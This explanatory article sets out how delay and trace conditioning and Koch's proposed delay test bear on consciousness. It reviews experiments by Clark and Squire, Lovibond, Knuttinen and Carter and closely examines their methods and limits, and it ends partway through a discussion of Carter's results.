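# Conditioning across a delay as a test of consciousness, and why the test was challenged

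## What are delay conditioning, trace conditioning and the delay test?

Delay conditioning and trace conditioning are laboratory procedures in which an animal or a person learns that one event predicts another. In delay conditioning, the warning signal is still on when the predicted event arrives. In trace conditioning, the signal stops before the event, often half a second or a second earlier. The delay test is a separate procedure, which the neuroscientist Christof Koch, then at Caltech, proposed for finding out whether a creature that cannot talk is conscious. The experimenter makes the creature wait a few seconds between perceiving something and acting on it, and sees whether it can still act correctly.

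The three are discussed together because two lines of research met around 2000. Koch and Francis Crick, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, by then thought that holding something in mind for a few seconds goes with being conscious. Robert Clark and Larry Squire, memory researchers in San Diego, reported in 1998 that people learned across an empty gap only if they knew which signal predicted what. Trace conditioning then looked like a practical version of the test that Crick and Koch wanted. Several other laboratories have since obtained different results, and critics have objected that a very simple program could bridge a gap. Assessing these claims requires knowing what happens in each procedure, which the names don't make clear.

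### A tone, a puff of air and a blink

Classical conditioning is the kind of learning that Ivan Pavlov studied in dogs. A neutral signal, the conditioned stimulus (CS), repeatedly comes before an event that matters to the learner, the unconditioned stimulus (US). The US causes a response without any learning. After enough pairings, the CS causes a similar response before the US arrives.

In most of the human work on awareness, the CS is a tone played through headphones and the US is a puff of air to the eye, which makes anyone blink. After a number of pairings, many people also begin to blink at the tone, so the eyelid is already closing when the air comes. This early blink is called the anticipatory response or conditioned response. According to *Effects of working memory load and CS-US intervals on delay eyeblink conditioning* (2023), the blink comes sooner after training with a short interval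 between tone and puff than with a long one, and the lid closes just before the puff is due.

### One trial of each kind

In *The role of contingency awareness in single-cue human eyeblink conditioning*, Lovibond and colleagues (2013) trained 82 students with the delay procedure and 84 with the trace procedure. One trial of each procedure went as follows.

| Time from the start of the tone | Delay trial | Trace trial |
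|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | Tone starts | Tone starts |
| 250 ms | Tone continues | Tone stops, silence begins |
| 750 ms | Blinks count from here | Blinks count from here |
| 1,250 ms | Puff starts, tone still on | Puff starts, after 1,000 ms of silence |
| 1,350 ms | Tone and puff stop together | Puff stops |

Both groups had 1,250 ms from the start of the tone to the start of the puff, so neither had more time to prepare. Only the trace group had a trace interval, the 1,000 ms of silence before the puff. A learner in the delay group still hears the tone when the blink has to come, so whatever in the nervous system responds to the tone can drive the eyelid at that moment. A learner in the trace group has by then heard nothing for most of a second, so some after-effect of the tone has to outlast it. This memory trace gives the procedure its name. Finke, Schippers and Klucken (2025), in *Intra-individual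 comparison of appetitive trace and delay conditioning in humans*, give the everyday example of a brief, distant sound from a predator that appears only later.

Delay conditioning requires memory, because the learner has to store the link between tone and puff from one trial to the next. The brain also has to track elapsed time, since a steady tone sounds the same after 300 ms as after 1,200 ms, yet a well-trained blink comes near the end of the tone. The only added demand in trace conditioning is bridging the gap between tone and puff.

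Gaps in human eyeblink studies usually last 500 to 1,000 ms, but other responses allow longer gaps. *Working memory and fear conditioning* (Carter, Hofstötter and colleagues, 2003), a study from Koch's own laboratory, used a mild electric shock to the fingers as the US and measured changes in the skin's electrical conductance, a sign of arousal. The CS lasted one second. In the delay version, the shock filled the last quarter of that second, and in the trace version, it came three seconds after the CS ended.

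People blink all the time, so the experimenter also needs a rule for which blinks count. Lovibond and colleagues counted a blink only if it fell within the last 500 ms before the puff and reached at least 20% of the size of that person's reflex blink. Knuttinen, Power and colleagues (2001), in *Awareness in Classical Differential Eyeblink Conditioning in Young and Aging Humans*, counted any blink that came more than 100 ms after the start of the CS and rose four standard deviations above the resting level for at least 10 ms. In a trial with a one-second gap, a blink at 400 ms could therefore count as learning under Knuttinen's rule but not under Lovibond's. A late window keeps out spontaneous blinks and the quick blink that any sudden sound can provoke. But results from laboratories with different rules are not strictly comparable, which is relevant to the disagreements between them.

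### Two signals instead of one

The procedure in the table is a single-cue design, with one signal and one outcome. Its weakness is that some people become jumpy in an experiment with air puffs and blink more at everything. To find out how much of the blinking came from learning, Lovibond and colleagues had to mix in trials without a tone and compare them with the tone trials.

Differential conditioning builds the comparison into the signals. The learner hears two sounds, say a pure tone and a burst of white noise. The puff always follows one of them (CS+) and never follows the other (CS−). Knuttinen and colleagues gave each participant 60 trials with the CS+ and 60 with the CS−, in random order except that neither kind came more than twice running, with 10 to 15 seconds between trials. For half the participants the tone was the CS+, for the other half the noise. The measure of learning is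 a subtraction:

differential score = % of CS+ trials with an anticipatory blink − % of CS− trials with an anticipatory blink

Someone who blinks early on 60% of the CS+ trials and 20% of the CS− trials scores 40, while someone who blinks at every sound scores zero. Clark and Squire's original finding came from this two-signal design, which Knuttinen and colleagues copied almost exactly.

Knuttinen and colleagues used trace intervals of 500 and 1,000 ms, each following a 250 ms sound. In the matching delay trials, the sounds lasted 850 and 1,350 ms and ended together with a 100 ms puff. The researchers named these conditions "delay 750" and "delay 1250" after the time from the start of the sound to the start of the puff, which is 100 ms shorter than the sound itself.

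Besides recording blinks, these experimenters test whether participants can report that the CS predicts the US, which is called contingency awareness. Knuttinen and colleagues told people that the study concerned the effects of distraction on memory, showed them a silent Charlie Chaplin film, and presented the sounds and puffs as the distractions. Afterwards the participants answered true-or-false questions, 17 of which dealt with the order of events, such as whether the tone predicted the puff. People with more than 13 correct answers counted as aware. The debate about human conditioning is about whether the people who learn to blink are the same people who have contingency awareness.

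### Koch's delay test

Koch set out the delay test in the closing chapter of his book *The Quest for Consciousness* (2004), which Caltech's magazine *Engineering & Science* printed the same year. The test starts from what he and Crick called zombie agents, which are fast, stereotyped systems that turn a sensation into a movement without conscious experience, as when a hand shapes itself to a glass. His example is a handshake, in which someone holds out a hand and you take it more or less automatically. Koch claims that a zombie agent could not do this if a delay came between the sight of the hand and the movement, because such systems work only in the present and have no short-term memory. A slower system, which he associates with consciousness, would have to take over.

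The test forces the organism to make a choice after a delay of a few seconds, for instance by making it hold back an instinctive response. Koch adds that the organism must manage this "without extensive learning". If it does, he argues, it must be using a planning system that in humans is closely tied to consciousness. He also predicts that the delayed response should disappear if an experimenter disables the nerve cells that underlie the conscious percept.

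Koch gave no protocol, and when the imaginary interviewer in his chapter complains that this is hardly rigorous, he replies that it is too early for formal definitions. His description leaves out at least one important detail, which is whether the stimulus stays present during the delay. If the outstretched hand stays in view throughout the wait, the organism needs self-restraint but no memory of the hand. A correct response shows that the organism remembered the stimulus only if the stimulus has gone. Koch's argument rests on short-term memory, so he presumably needs the version in which the stimulus disappears. For example, an experimenter might show a dog which of two boxes holds food, lower a screen for five seconds, and then let the dog choose.

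| | What the learner must store | For how long | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay conditioning | The link between CS and US, and when the US is due | From trial to trial; no gap to bridge within a trial | An anticipatory response to the CS (with two signals, more responses to the CS+ than to the CS−) |
| Trace conditioning | The same, plus a trace of the CS after it has stopped | Usually 500 to 1,000 ms for blinks; 3 seconds in the shock study by Carter and colleagues | The same as in delay conditioning |
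| Delay test | What it has just perceived, and what to do about it | A few seconds | A correct choice, or a response held back, after the wait and without extensive training |

"Pass" is a slightly misleading word for the two conditioning procedures, because the human studies mostly compare the average scores of groups, while a test of consciousness has to give a result for one animal or one patient.

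### Three meanings of "delay"

In delay conditioning, there is no gap between the signal and the unconditioned stimulus (US). The science magazine *Discover*, in a post about this research, called it "unhelpfully named". The name makes more sense given how Pavlov's laboratory used the word. A reflex there was "delayed" if the signal ran alone for a good while, for instance thirty seconds, before the US joined it. The delay is the time from the start of the signal to the start of the US, and the signal continues throughout.

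The phrase "delay conditioning test of consciousness" mixes up at least two things. Clark and Squire linked awareness to *trace* conditioning. In their data, people learned under the delay procedure whether or not they knew what predicted the puff, so on their account an animal that masters delay conditioning has given no sign of consciousness. Koch's delay test need not involve conditioning of any kind.

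The specialist literature has helped blur the second distinction. In *Sea Slugs, Subliminal Pictures, and Vegetative State Patients*, Bekinschtein, Peeters and colleagues (2011) describe human trace learning as a potential "Turing-test" of consciousness and cite Koch's book for the idea. (Alan Turing proposed in 1950 to judge a machine's intelligence by whether its conversation could pass for a person's.) Koch does make that comparison in his closing chapter, but he applies it to the delay test rather than trace learning. He also links the two procedures himself, saying that his laboratory was developing a mouse version of the test with Pavlovian conditioning.

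Trace conditioning and the delay test both require something to persist after a stimulus has gone. In trace conditioning, though, the learner has to act before an event, at roughly the right moment, whereas in the delay test it has to hold off and then choose. The usual eyeblink gap is also several times shorter than the wait Koch had in mind. Koch's test also excludes "extensive" learning. He never said how much that is, but the 60 pairings of sound and puff used by Knuttinen and colleagues would seem to qualify. Carter and colleagues used 20 pairings of sound and shock. Evidence about trace conditioning therefore bears only indirectly on the delay test.

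### Three things that "consciousness" can mean here

Like "delay", the word "awareness" is ambiguous. Koch says in the same chapter that he uses "awareness" and "consciousness" to mean the same thing, and that the only difference is that "awareness" is better received in grant applications. In the conditioning literature, "awareness" usually means a score on a questionnaire.

One sense of consciousness is having any experience at all, which is what Koch means when he wonders whether it feels like anything to be a snail. Another is awareness of a particular stimulus, such as consciously hearing the tone. Experimenters can separate this from mere detection by masking a stimulus, so that the nervous system registers it but the person cannot report it. The third is contingency awareness, the knowledge that the tone predicts the puff.

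A person can easily have the first two without the last. Someone absorbed in the Chaplin film, for example, may hear the sounds and feel the puffs without realizing that they are connected. A person can also be in an intermediate state, expecting a puff without knowing why it is coming. *Awareness and differential eyeblink conditioning* (2020), from a group based at Auburn University, counts only knowing why as contingency awareness. Nobody doubts that people still have experiences after damage to the hippocampus, a brain structure needed for forming new conscious memories. *Discover* notes that they seem perfectly normal apart from their amnesia, yet they cannot do trace conditioning.

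Delay conditioning could at best measure contingency awareness, and only if Lovibond and colleagues are right. They found that people who knew the contingency conditioned better in both delay and trace conditioning. If Clark and Squire are right, delay conditioning measures none of the three.

Trace conditioning, too, measures contingency awareness at best. In humans, this awareness also implies consciousness, because a person who consciously knows that a tone predicts a puff is plainly having experiences. But failing the test is very weak evidence that a subject is not conscious, since the amnesic patients fail it and are conscious.

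The delay test comes nearest to testing awareness of a stimulus. After five seconds, the dog needs information about the one thing it has just seen, not a rule built up over dozens of trials. Koch wants to conclude from this that the dog has experiences, which depends on a connection between planning and consciousness that he draws from humans. A failure would also be hard to interpret, because Koch himself thinks that consciousness can consist of something as elementary as pain, and an animal in pain might be unable to hold back for three seconds.

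## Why did Crick and Koch tie consciousness to short-term memory?

Koch's link between memory and consciousness came from his earlier work with Crick, not from the delay test. The two had been working on consciousness together since the late 1980s. In their first joint paper on it, *Towards a neurobiological theory of consciousness* (1990), they wrote that consciousness "depends crucially" on some fairly short-term form of memory and on attention, which deals with one thing after another. They had no new experiment to show this. By their own account, most elements of the theory came from other people, and the idea that consciousness requires memory was more than a century old.

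Crick and Koch supported this link with evidence from patients. People with certain kinds of brain damage cannot form new long-term memories of events but otherwise seem fully conscious, so consciousness does not need long-term memory. However, nobody had reported a conscious person who had lost all forms of short-term memory. This is fairly weak evidence that consciousness needs short-term memory, because someone without any could not remember a question long enough to answer it, and a doctor might well think they were unconscious.

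### Two kinds of memory and two kinds of awareness

Crick and Koch distinguished two kinds of short-term memory and suggested that each supports its own form of awareness. Iconic memory stores a large amount of simple visual detail, such as the slant or movement of edges, but loses it within about half a second. It would support "fleeting awareness", which takes in the richness of a whole scene, though Crick and Koch were not sure that this form exists. Working memory stores far less (people often put the limit at seven items) but keeps it for seconds, or longer if the person rehearses it, as with a telephone number. It would support "working awareness", which covers only what the person attends to.

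A delay of a few seconds outlasts iconic memory, so Koch's later test could detect only working awareness. If fleeting awareness exists, an animal could have it and still fail the test, because it would lose the contents within half a second. The gaps of 500 to 1,000 ms in human eyeblink studies are close to the limit of iconic memory, but those studies mostly use sounds, and Crick and Koch's figure is for vision.

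When you look at a friend who is talking, neurons in one part of the visual cortex respond to the movement of the face, neurons in another part respond to its colour, and neurons in the auditory cortex respond to the words. The binding problem is the question of how the brain marks all this activity as belonging to one person. To explain this, Crick and Koch proposed in 1990 that attention selects a location, that the neurons responding to whatever is there begin to fire in step, roughly 40 to 70 times a second, and that the object then enters working memory. They liked the idea that the rhythm itself activates working memory, but conceded that no experiment supported it.

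In the 2004 chapter printed in *Engineering & Science*, Koch writes that he and Crick no longer think such oscillations are necessary for consciousness. "Consciousness and Neurosurgery" (Crick, Koch and colleagues, 2004) describes a competition between groups of neurons, each representing a different interpretation of the scene. The winning group stays active for at least several hundred milliseconds and so strongly affects regions involved in thinking and planning. The theory therefore still includes some persistence, but much less than the few seconds of the delay test. On this account, a person could be conscious of something and be unable to use it five seconds later.

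### Zombie agents and the outstretched hand

In 1990 Crick and Koch set aside several questions, including what consciousness is for, whether animals such as octopuses and fruit flies have it, and what happens in sleepwalking. The delay test, which Koch later proposed as a way to investigate flies and sleepwalkers, depends on an answer to the first question. In 1995 he and Crick took up that question and suggested that consciousness serves to plan and to deal quickly with many different contingencies. Koch compares what a person is aware of at any moment to the contents of a computer's cache, a small memory that the processor can quickly access. He thinks some immediate form of memory helps give the planning parts of the brain access to a compact summary of the current situation.

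The contrast with unconscious behaviour became more prominent in the following years. Crick and Koch opened their 1998 review, "Consciousness and neuroscience", by asking how the brain processes that go with consciousness differ from those that do not. The review also covers fast "on-line" systems, such as those that let a tennis player react to a serve before consciously seeing the ball. Students discussed the review in a seminar, and their comments appear on Serendip's *Consciousness and Neuroscience* (1999). They picked out its hypothesis that the brain always uses the quickest pathway suited to the situation, and one objected that Crick and Koch gave neither evidence for this nor a way to test it.

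In the short essay *On the zombie within*, Koch and Crick (2001) argued that science had found credible evidence of automatic, unconscious systems in the primate brain. They dismissed much of Freud's account of the unconscious as myth. By "unconscious" they meant any neuronal activity that does not produce conscious sensation, thought or memory. They borrowed the word "zombie" from philosophy, where it means an imaginary being that behaves just like a person but feels nothing. Koch did not find that concept useful, and he and Crick used the word for the automatic routines inside an ordinary conscious person.

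The outstretched hand shows why such a routine should need no memory. While the hand is in view, the light reaching the eye carries information about where the hand is and how it is turned, which is all the movement requires. A system that converts this input directly into commands to the arm doesn't need to store anything. If the hand disappears, the input stops, and the guidance should stop too. According to Koch, a zombie agent would then fail because "it didn't evolve to deal with that".

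Koch does not think an animal built only from zombie agents is impossible. In a newspaper profile by Wertheim (2003), *The Zombie Within*, he says that with enough sensors and effectors a zombie "could pretty much do anything". But such an animal would need a separate agent for every combination of input and output. If there were, say, 100 kinds of situation and 50 kinds of action, there would be 5,000 combinations, and the number would multiply again if the animal also had to be able to act after various delays. Koch argues that a mammal's skull has no room for so many agents, so evolution produced one flexible system instead of many rigid ones. This makes it likely that a complex animal has some general-purpose system, but it does not show that the system has to be conscious. When Koch's imaginary interviewer asks why planning should be accompanied by feeling, Koch replies that there is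 no accepted answer.

### The woman who could post a letter

The best evidence that automatic systems do not store information comes from a woman with brain damage from carbon monoxide poisoning. Crick and colleagues describe her as able to see motion, colour and texture but not the shape or orientation of objects. She does no better than chance when asked which way a slot is tilted, yet she can accurately post a letter through it. She can no longer do this if there is a short delay before she posts the letter.

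This result is close to a ready-made delay test. The patient can make the immediate movement without consciously seeing the slot's tilt, but she fails at the delayed one. This suggests that what a person can use after a delay is what the person consciously saw, which is the connection Koch needs. Another possible explanation is that the poisoning damaged the parts of her brain that analyse shape, and that short-term memory for shape depends on those parts whether or not their activity is conscious. Either way, the finding concerns only the automatic system that guides the hand by sight, so it falls far short of establishing a general rule about automatic systems.

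Crick and colleagues also discuss epileptic seizures in which people carry on with complicated activities and remember nothing afterwards. One man would set out for work on his bicycle and occasionally find himself riding back home. These seizures affect the brain's system for forming memories, as Crick and colleagues acknowledge, so he may have been conscious on the way but formed no memory of it. If he was not conscious, his case is awkward for Koch, because turning round and cycling home seems to require some short-term memory. The familiar streets might instead have cued each movement, but nobody can tell from the anecdote.

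Philosophers have since disputed how much ordinary behaviour unconscious vision controls. Christopher Mole questioned the usual reading of the evidence in 2009. In *The Case for Zombie Agency*, Wu replied that zombie agency, or action guided by unconscious vision, is real but that the evidence supports only a minimal form. A more limited zombie agency would leave fewer examples to support the claim that automatic systems have no memory.

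### The test as Koch stated it

In the 2004 chapter, Koch's test requires an organism to choose correctly after a few seconds, for instance by holding back an instinctive response, and to do so "without extensive learning". If it succeeds, he infers that it has a planning module that, "at least in humans, is closely linked to consciousness". He predicts that disabling the neurons underlying the conscious percept would abolish the delayed response.

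It is unclear from Koch's lines whether the stimulus stays in view during the wait. In Wertheim's version it doesn't, because you see the outstretched hand, close your eyes, wait several seconds and only then shake it. So the task tests memory as well as self-restraint.

Koch does not explain the condition about learning, but what he says about habits suggests that it is meant to exclude behaviour that has become automatic through practice. He thinks people perform any well-rehearsed activity best without conscious thought, and he counts tying shoelaces and driving to work among the zombie behaviours. Practice, then, creates new zombie agents. An animal trained over thousands of trials with a five-second wait might have acquired a zombie agent that could cope with that wait, so its success would not be evidence of consciousness.

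The prediction about disabling neurons needs a control that Koch leaves out. An animal might fail after the treatment because it can no longer see, move or care about the food. To rule this out, the experimenter would have to show that the animal still responds correctly when there is no delay, as the woman with the letter does. Even then, the result would show only that the disabled neurons are necessary for the memory. The experimenter would have to know beforehand whether they are also the neurons of consciousness.

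### Infants, sleepwalkers, mice and flies

Koch intended the test for animals, babies and patients who cannot easily communicate their experiences, and he says it is good enough for "sleepwalkers, monkeys, mice, and flies". He also hoped for a "conscious-ometer" to help doctors monitor consciousness in premature babies, people with severe autism or dementia, and patients too injured to speak or signal. Wertheim presents this as an application of the delay test, but Koch describes it in his chapter as a technique for tracking the relevant neurons, which scientists would first have to find. The difference matters because many of these patients could not take a test that requires a movement. Crick and Koch had pointed out in 1990 that surgical patients usually receive drugs that block both voluntary and involuntary movements.

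Koch most wanted to use mice. In an undated abstract, *Towards the Neurophysiological and Molecular Tools to Identify the Neuronal Correlates*, he explains that biologists have their best genetic tools in mice, while most research on the neurons of consciousness uses monkeys. With these tools, an experimenter could switch off one population of neurons in an adult animal and later switch it on again. Koch planned to look for rodent behaviours that require awareness in humans, with classical conditioning and fear conditioning among the candidates. He told Wertheim that he would also like to know whether genetic engineering could produce a "zombie mouse", an animal without conscious awareness.

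This plan depends on the assumption that normal mice are conscious. Koch calls it reasonable to assume that most mammals have at least rudimentary awareness, and *The Neuronal Basis of Visual Consciousness* (2004), a chapter written in 2002, makes the same assumption about rodents. This is a sensible starting point for finding the neurons involved, but an experimenter who starts there cannot then count the mice's success in the task as evidence that they are conscious. Koch made no such assumption about flies, so the evidence for their consciousness would have to come from the test itself.

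Pavlovian conditioning across a delay, called trace conditioning, was an odd test of consciousness given what Crick and Koch had written in 1990. They thought the hippocampal system was unlikely to be essential for consciousness, since people with severe damage to it are conscious and can still remember things briefly. Trace conditioning depends on the hippocampus, so an animal that failed at it after hippocampal damage might still have been conscious and had the short-term memory that the theory requires.

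### The argument in steps

Koch never set out his reasoning as a formal argument. Written out, it comes to something like this:

1. To respond correctly after a stimulus has gone, an organism needs stored information about it.
2. Fast, automatic systems do not store that information.
3. So a slower system, able to hold information and plan, must have produced the response.
4. In humans, the use of this slower system goes with consciousness.
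5. The organism in the test resembles humans in this respect.
6. So an organism that passes is probably conscious.

A delayed response requires stored information (1) almost by definition, but that information need not be stored in the brain. A dog that keeps its nose pointed at the right box for five seconds is storing the answer in its posture. An experimenter can prevent this by turning the dog around during the delay.

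The claim that automatic systems store nothing (2) is empirical, and it is too narrow for the argument. Koch defines zombie agents as rapid and stereotyped. Even if such systems have no memory, slower unconscious systems might, in which case the conclusion in step 3 could be true and the organism still not be conscious. Koch himself allows for something like this. He suggests that the front of the brain, which plans, acts like a little person watching the sensory areas at the back, and that this little person may be unconscious. *Christof Koch, Zombie-Monger* (2003), a blog post responding to Wertheim's profile, objects more bluntly that reflexive circuits can also plan and have short-term memories.

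The 1990 paper also gives good reasons to doubt that storage alone is strong evidence of consciousness. Crick and Koch list several ways in which a synapse, the junction between two nerve cells, temporarily changes strength after use. One such change fades with a time constant of about seven seconds, and another lasts from thirty seconds to minutes. Researchers first found an effect of this kind at the junction between nerve and muscle, where nobody expects to find consciousness. Information can evidently outlast a stimulus by several seconds in very simple tissue. The argument therefore has to be about working memory in particular, which holds information that the organism can use flexibly. A correct response after a delay does not by itself show that the organism has working memory.

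The inference from memory to consciousness rests on the claim about humans (4), and the claim about resemblance (5) extends it to other species. The claim about humans is also empirical, but the evidence from 1990 concerns the opposite direction. If no conscious person lacks short-term memory, then an organism without it is probably not conscious. Wertheim reports Koch's view this way, with a lack of short-term memory as a sign that consciousness is missing too. The delay test instead infers consciousness from the presence of memory, which does not follow, just as a heartbeat is poor evidence of consciousness even though every conscious person has a working heart.

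Koch claims only that the organism is *probably* conscious, so it may be fairer to treat a pass as evidence and ask how strong it is. By Bayes' rule,

odds of consciousness after a pass = odds before × (chance of a pass if conscious ÷ chance of a pass if not conscious)

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that conscious animals pass the test 90% of the time. If unconscious animals pass 1% of the time, a pass multiplies the odds that an animal is conscious by 90. If they pass 45% of the time, it only doubles those odds. The observation that conscious people always have short-term memory supports a high pass rate for conscious animals. It isn't evidence about how often unconscious animals pass, and the value of the test depends mostly on that rate.

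Crick and Koch noted that a task can be remembered well enough "without one being vividly conscious of it all the time". They cited an experiment in which about 15% of the neurons in a region of the monkey's visual cortex kept firing for 10 to 20 seconds after the stimulus, but they did not assume that this activity was conscious throughout. Their argument could still hold if a person has to be conscious of a stimulus at the start in order to use it later. Testing this would require a task that people can do across a delay if they are aware of the relevant fact, but not if they are unaware of it. Crick and Koch had no such task in 1990, but Clark and Squire's trace conditioning experiment appeared to provide one eight years later.

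## What did Clark and Squire find?

Robert Clark and Larry Squire came to the question from research on memory. In *Classical-Conditioning and Brain Systems*, Clark and Squire (1998) note that animals with a damaged hippocampus learn delay conditioning but fail at trace conditioning. This is surprising because an early blink looks like a reflex, while the hippocampus supports memories that people can consciously recall, such as what they had for breakfast. Clark and Squire suspected that learning across a gap draws on conscious memory too. If so, the people who learn across a gap should be the ones who can report what predicts the puff.

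### The 1998 experiment

Clark and Squire tested healthy volunteers and amnesic patients with hippocampal damage on two versions of delay conditioning and two of trace conditioning. All four versions used two sounds. Knuttinen and colleagues later copied the set-up, including the silent film and the true-or-false questions.

Clark, in *Eyeblink Classical Conditioning, Awareness, and Brain Systems*, a set of lecture slides, plots the differential scores over six blocks of 20 trials.

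| | Delay conditioning | Trace conditioning |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers who knew the rule | Learned (7 people) | Learned (7 people) |
| Volunteers who did not know it | Learned (3 or 7 people) | Did not learn (7 people) |
| Amnesic patients | Learned at a normal rate (4 people) | Did not learn (4 people) |

Clark gives the number of unaware volunteers for delay conditioning as three on one slide and seven on another. The number matters because Clark and Squire claim that awareness made no difference to delay conditioning, and three people are too few to rule out even a large difference. Their claim about trace conditioning is better supported because it rests on a difference they did find. Lovibond and colleagues (2011) later used the same procedure and disagreed about delay conditioning in *Awareness is necessary for differential trace and delay eyeblink conditioning in humans*.

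The patients are the less informative group. None learned across the gap or showed knowledge of the rule afterwards, but damage to the hippocampus could have caused both failures separately. A patient might also have worked out the rule during the session and forgotten it before the questionnaire. The unaware volunteers had no such damage, yet they performed much like the patients. So a working hippocampus was not enough for trace conditioning, and knowing the rule also seemed to be necessary.

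Much depends on what "unaware" means. Knuttinen and colleagues classed a person with 13 right answers out of 17 as unaware. Guessing every answer would produce 13 or more right only about 2.5% of the time, so someone with that score probably knew something about the order of events. In *Conditioning, awareness, and the hippocampus*, a commentary on the experiment, LaBar and Disterhoft (1998) raised the difficulty of assessing awareness and of showing that it is necessary for learning.

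### Changing what people know

In the 1998 study, some volunteers worked out the rule on their own and others didn't. Those who did may have been more alert, or more bothered by the puffs, and either could have helped them learn. Clark and Squire (1999), in *Human Eyeblink Classical Conditioning*, therefore tried to control who became aware of the rule. They gave two groups a second task that demanded attention, one group during delay conditioning and the other during trace conditioning. They explained the rule to two other groups before trace conditioning, and one of these also did the second task.

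Distracting people with a second task disrupted trace conditioning but not delay conditioning. Telling people the rule, with no second task, improved trace conditioning. According to Clark's slides, the two distracted groups had nine people each, and the group that was only told the rule had eight. He plots their results against those of seven aware and seven unaware volunteers, apparently the ones from the year before.

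Explaining the rule is the better of the two manipulations because it changes little besides what people know. Its weakness is that people who know a puff is coming can close their eyes on purpose, and so look conditioned when they aren't. Distraction probably does keep people from noticing the rule, but it also takes up attention and working memory. Trace conditioning might need those directly, so distraction could prevent it even if awareness of the rule isn't necessary.

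Clark and Squire told some people the rule before they did the second task, and the task still disrupted their trace conditioning. If distraction prevented trace conditioning only by keeping people from learning the rule, these people should have been conditioned, because they already knew it. Knowing the rule may help only if the person has it in mind while the sounds are playing, or distraction may interfere with bridging the gap itself, whatever the person knows. The result fits either explanation, and on both, having learned the rule at some point is not enough.

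### Knowledge and blinking, trial by trial

A questionnaire given at the end cannot show whether the knowledge or the blinking came first. People might notice that they keep blinking at the tone and conclude that the tone predicts the puff, in which case awareness would be a result of conditioning. Joseph Manns, a graduate student, worked on this problem with Clark and Squire in a 2000 study, which Clark summarises in his slides. Fourteen people pressed a button during trace conditioning when they expected a puff, so the experimenters could plot the button presses and the blinks side by side, in blocks of five trials. Another 12 people predicted their own blinks instead, presumably so that the experimenters could see how predicting itself affected awareness.

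Knowledge and conditioned blinking developed roughly in parallel. If the blinks had come well before the knowledge, that would have been strong evidence against Clark and Squire's account, so the account could have failed this test. But the two would also be expected to develop in parallel if something else, such as attention to the sounds, produced both. Averages can also hide differences in timing between participants. If half the participants understood the rule ten trials before they began to blink and the other half ten trials after, the two average curves would still rise together. Asking people to predict puffs also encourages them to look for a rule, which the silent film was meant to discourage.

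In 2001, Manns, Clark and Squire next published a study of the simpler procedure with a single tone. Twenty people had delay conditioning and 20 had trace conditioning, and six people in each group were aware and 14 unaware. The correlation between awareness scores and the percentage of conditioned blinks was +0.49 for trace conditioning and −0.13 for delay conditioning. They expected this pattern, but groups of 20 give imprecise correlations. The 95% confidence interval for delay conditioning runs from about −0.54 to +0.33. The difference between the two correlations also falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p ≈ 0.052).

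One experiment in the series, also from 2001, used the gambler's fallacy, a common mistake about chance. The tone came sometimes with a puff and sometimes alone, in an irregular order, with runs of up to four trials of the same kind. Before each trial, people rated how strongly they expected a puff, from −3 to +3. After several tones without a puff, most people feel that one is due, and after several puffs in a row they expect a break. Simple associative learning should have the opposite effect, because each pairing strengthens the link between tone and puff and each tone alone weakens it. Blinks should then become more likely after a run of puffs.

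Both groups committed the gambler's fallacy in their ratings, expecting a puff less after a run of pairings. The 18 people who had trace conditioning were most likely to blink when they most expected a puff. The 20 who had delay conditioning were most likely to blink after a run of pairings, even though that was when they least expected a puff.

This seems to be the best evidence in the series that the two procedures engage different processes, because the comparison is within each person and does not depend on a cut-off for awareness. People in the trace group may instead have been closing their eyes on purpose when they expected a puff, but that would leave unexplained why people in the delay group, who had the same expectations, did not.

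### Two memory systems

Clark and Squire's explanation relies on the already well-established distinction between declarative and nondeclarative memory. Declarative memory is memory for facts and events that a person can consciously recall, and it depends on the hippocampus and neighbouring areas. Nondeclarative memory covers skills, habits and simple conditioning, which appear in a person's behaviour. Amnesic patients can acquire some nondeclarative memories normally while forgetting the sessions in which they acquired them.

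On this account, delay conditioning is nondeclarative. The cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps time and coordinate movement, can work with parts of the brainstem to learn the link between tone and puff. Clark calls declarative knowledge "superfluous" here. A person may notice the link, but noticing it does not help them learn to blink at the tone.

Trace conditioning also uses the cerebellum and brainstem, but it requires the hippocampus and parts of the cortex as well, including the prefrontal cortex. Clark and Squire conclude that trace conditioning depends on the hippocampus because the learner has to acquire conscious knowledge during the session. They suggest that trace conditioning may provide a way to study awareness in nonhuman animals. If an animal needs a declarative memory system to learn across a gap, and that system produces conscious knowledge in people,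 it may do so in the animal too.

The account explains why the same brain damage and the same lack of knowledge prevent trace conditioning but spare delay conditioning. It explains less clearly what the knowledge does. Knowing that a tone predicts a puff does not by itself maintain a trace of the tone through a second of silence or close the eyelid at the right moment. The hippocampus might bridge the gap by some unconscious process and separately make the rule available for report. This possibility is compatible with everything the account says about the hippocampus, and the lesion evidence does not exclude it. The evidence against it is that healthy people who did not know the rule failed to learn trace conditioning, so the account depends heavily on the small groups described above.

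### Koch's laboratory tries it with shocks

Christof Koch thought this work might lead to experiments on mice. Carter, the first author of the Caltech study of working memory and fear conditioning, later wrote in his thesis that Koch had initiated it, in a field where the group had no experience. Carter and colleagues chose electric shocks and skin conductance over air puffs and eyeblinks because fear conditioning takes far fewer trials, works with longer gaps and is easy to do in rodents. Squire edited the paper for the journal.

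Carter and colleagues varied how much working memory a distraction used, rather than testing only whether it disrupted conditioning. Their participants, aged 18 to 31, watched the digits 1 to 4 appear on a screen about once a second. In the easiest task, called 0-back, they pressed a key whenever one particular digit appeared. In 1-back, they pressed it when a digit matched the one before, and in 2-back, when it matched the digit two places earlier. The 2-back task is demanding because participants have to update two remembered digits every second. All three tasks use the same screen and key, so differences between them should come mostly from the load on memory.

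Carter and colleagues ran 14 groups, with six people in each two-sound group and four in each single-sound group. A "yes" in the table means that the signal for shock produced a significantly larger skin response than the comparison. A dash means they did not run that condition.

| Task during conditioning | Delay, two sounds | Trace, two sounds | Delay, one sound | Trace, one sound | Trace, one sound, told the rule |
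|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 0-back | – | – | – | No | Yes |
| 1-back | Yes | No | – | – | – |
| 2-back | No | No | Yes | No | No |

Trace conditioning was clearly the more easily disrupted of the two. Even the 0-back task, which requires remembering one digit for 20 minutes, abolished it in people who did not know the rule. Telling people the rule restored it under the 0-back task but not under the 2-back task. Clark and Squire had found much the same in 1999 with people who knew the rule and were then distracted.

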